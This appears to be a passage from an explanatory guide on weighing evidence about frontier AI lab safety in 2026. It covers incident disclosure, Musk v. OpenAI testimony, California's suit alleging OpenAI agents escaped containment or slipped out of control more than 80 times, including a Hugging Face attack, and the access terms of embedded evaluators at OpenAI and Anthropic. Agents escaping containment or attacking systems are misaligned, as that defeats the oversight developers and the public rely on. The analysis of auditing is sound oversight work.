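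It helps to record when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the company disclosed it. Without the discovery date, nobody can tell whether a late disclosure came from poor monitoring or reluctance to publish.

The law did little to speed this up. KQED reports that California requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Developers report qualifying incidents to the state, not to the public.

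When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The lack of disclosures from the others, like other gaps in the public record, is poor evidence that they contain their models better.

### Testimony, allegations and findings

The *Musk v. OpenAI* trial in spring 2026 produced sworn evidence about an internal safety approval. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video deposition, answering lawyers' questions under oath outside the courtroom.

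According to The Verge, as relayed in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. She said this was incorrect. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

Murati's testimony is much stronger evidence of practice than the framework's description of the approval process, because she worked there and risked prosecution if she lied. But it covers only one conversation, and the reported exchange doesn't show that the model skipped the review, since Murati could have sent the model to the board anyway. She left OpenAI in 2024, so she can't say how the approvals in the April 2025 framework have worked. She also had possible reasons for hostility, since she briefly replaced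 Altman in 2023 and now runs a competing company. The transcript is a better source for her account than Dupré's article, which is two steps away from it.

*Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost in May. According to *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Associated Press, 2026), the judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The jury therefore neither confirmed nor rejected Murati's account of the approval.

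Sworn evidence can also be opinion. Musk's lawyers paid the computer scientist Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour as an expert witness. He testified that the race between companies was itself dangerous, which is an expert's opinion about AI, not an observation of what OpenAI's staff did.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, is at a much earlier stage. The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned behaviour since July.

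One allegation in California's complaint against OpenAI is stronger in some accounts than in others. According to IBTimes UK, the state says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident "only one of 80 known incidents". *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the allegation as agents escaping containment more than 80 times. That is a stronger claim, because an agent could ignore its instructions without leaving the test environment. IBTimes UK warns that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

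| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Sworn testimony |
| OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to the state | Allegation about an admission |
| OpenAI missed signs of earlier escapes | Allegation |
| Musk's claims against OpenAI fail | Jury's verdict, which doesn't cover safety approvals |

If the California case continues, the state may be able to obtain monitoring logs and question the staff who ran the tests. That evidence could matter more to historians than the case's outcome, although the parties may settle before any of it becomes public.

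### Staff accounts

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the three now fear OpenAI is retreating from Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

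Their statements combine observations with conclusions about motive. In a statement included in thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mikita Balesni recalls outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week there, which he was in a position to see. Korbak writes that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that the company "wants to quietly walk back". He may be right, but this is his interpretation of the company's intentions.

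According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals involved inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The dispute gives the three a reason to criticise OpenAI and OpenAI a reason to discredit them. It may also discourage current employees from talking to evaluators.

Current employees can mislead without meaning to. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, in which users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Over roughly the same period, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The figures measure different things, and an engineer who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run. But a researcher who had only the employees'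 answers could easily have overestimated how much the company's progress had sped up.

### The terms of inside access

An embedded evaluator can compare staff accounts with internal documents and logs, which no other outsider can normally do. How much the public learns from this depends on the contract. These are the terms of three arrangements from 2026:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November |
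|---|---|---|---|
| People | One researcher from each | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff |
| Publication | A broad summary | Findings without Anthropic's approval | Two reports |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose where | Narrowly defined, and METR can question redactions publicly | Only for confidential information, and Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

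The Reuters journalists Soni and Mehraj describe the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a summary was made public on 22 October. The evaluators found several weaknesses, including in the system that monitors AI agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

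They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. Their findings are therefore useful for understanding OpenAI's defences around the time of the Hugging Face attack, but less useful for judging the system OpenAI was using when the summary came out three months later.

METR's terms at Anthropic are more generous. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits, but that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic has planned three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio's published review contains no serious criticism, readers won't know whether SecureBio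 had none or Anthropic didn't approve its publication.

OpenAI announced its larger programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the people and systems controlling them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

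Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told the US broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

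OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no common standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also said the work supports its commitment to independent assessments under the White House accord it signed in September. That could be true even if the programme falls short of Altman's promise, which is separate from the accord. Under the terms published so far, assessors get far less access than an employee has.

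As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For readers of safety frameworks, this is a more important limitation. The closest any work comes is a longer assessment that Transluce and OpenAI hope to start in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform model release decisions.

### METR's November reports

METR does not appear to have published anything under its October terms with Anthropic yet. It published two reports on the company on 5 November, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying this work began earlier and is separate from the embedded programme.

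Both reports still go well beyond what METR could do a few weeks earlier. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. It had used the model through an ordinary programming interface for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, though METR approved the final text. METR said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

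METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her comment doesn't contradict the review, which covered models from July, whereas METR's main report covered October.

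Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold is a close call. The version 3.0 threshold is two years of progress in one, or double the earlier rate. METR estimated the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two. METR also attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but not necessarily all of it. If AI caused 60% of the increase, it would have raised the rate to only about 1.5 times the earlier one (1 + 0.6 × 0.9). Judging whether Anthropic crossed the threshold also requires the wording in force in October. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands.

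Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could increase the danger by showing other developers how to speed up.

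The defence is plausible, and it would also be convenient for a company with commercial secrets. METR used its right to disclose the redactions to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. They couldn't have known this in the summer pilot at OpenAI. Large redactions are also avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

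### Independence, staffing and levels of assurance

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries some of the experts Reuters consulted. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, but that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because METR can't do this work if companies stop giving it access. These arrangements are voluntary, unlike the audits that Illinois requires.

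*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring auditors to disclose financial relationships, using standard terms to prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and making people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. OpenAI's November announcement has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI has addressed at least some of these suggestions. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI chose. These contributors know the work well and also stand to benefit if companies commission more of it.

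Staffing is a simpler problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave a lot unexamined. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive in the same article and calls the arrangement the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

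Krell's objection affects reports that find no problems more than critical ones. Suppose a company has 100 safety procedures, its staff ignore five of them, and evaluators have time to check 20 chosen at random. The evaluators have about a 32% chance of finding nothing wrong. But if they find an ignored procedure, that finding holds however many others they missed. Two researchers found several weaknesses at OpenAI in three weeks, so even a very small team can produce useful evidence.

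Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Auditors depend less on what the company tells them as the levels rise, and at the highest level they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Under AAL-2, auditors would see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation more broadly. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

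METR's access at Anthropic appears to meet much of what AAL-2 requires, but METR hasn't yet published the assessment of the whole company that AAL-2 also requires. OpenAI's November projects are closer to AAL-1 because each covers a small part of the company's work. Neither company's evaluators can rule out deception. The fired OpenAI researchers object that OpenAI could easily hide things under its terms, and Anthropic could probably hide some things from METR too, though less easily.

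Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and systems. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

More access wouldn't solve every problem. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.
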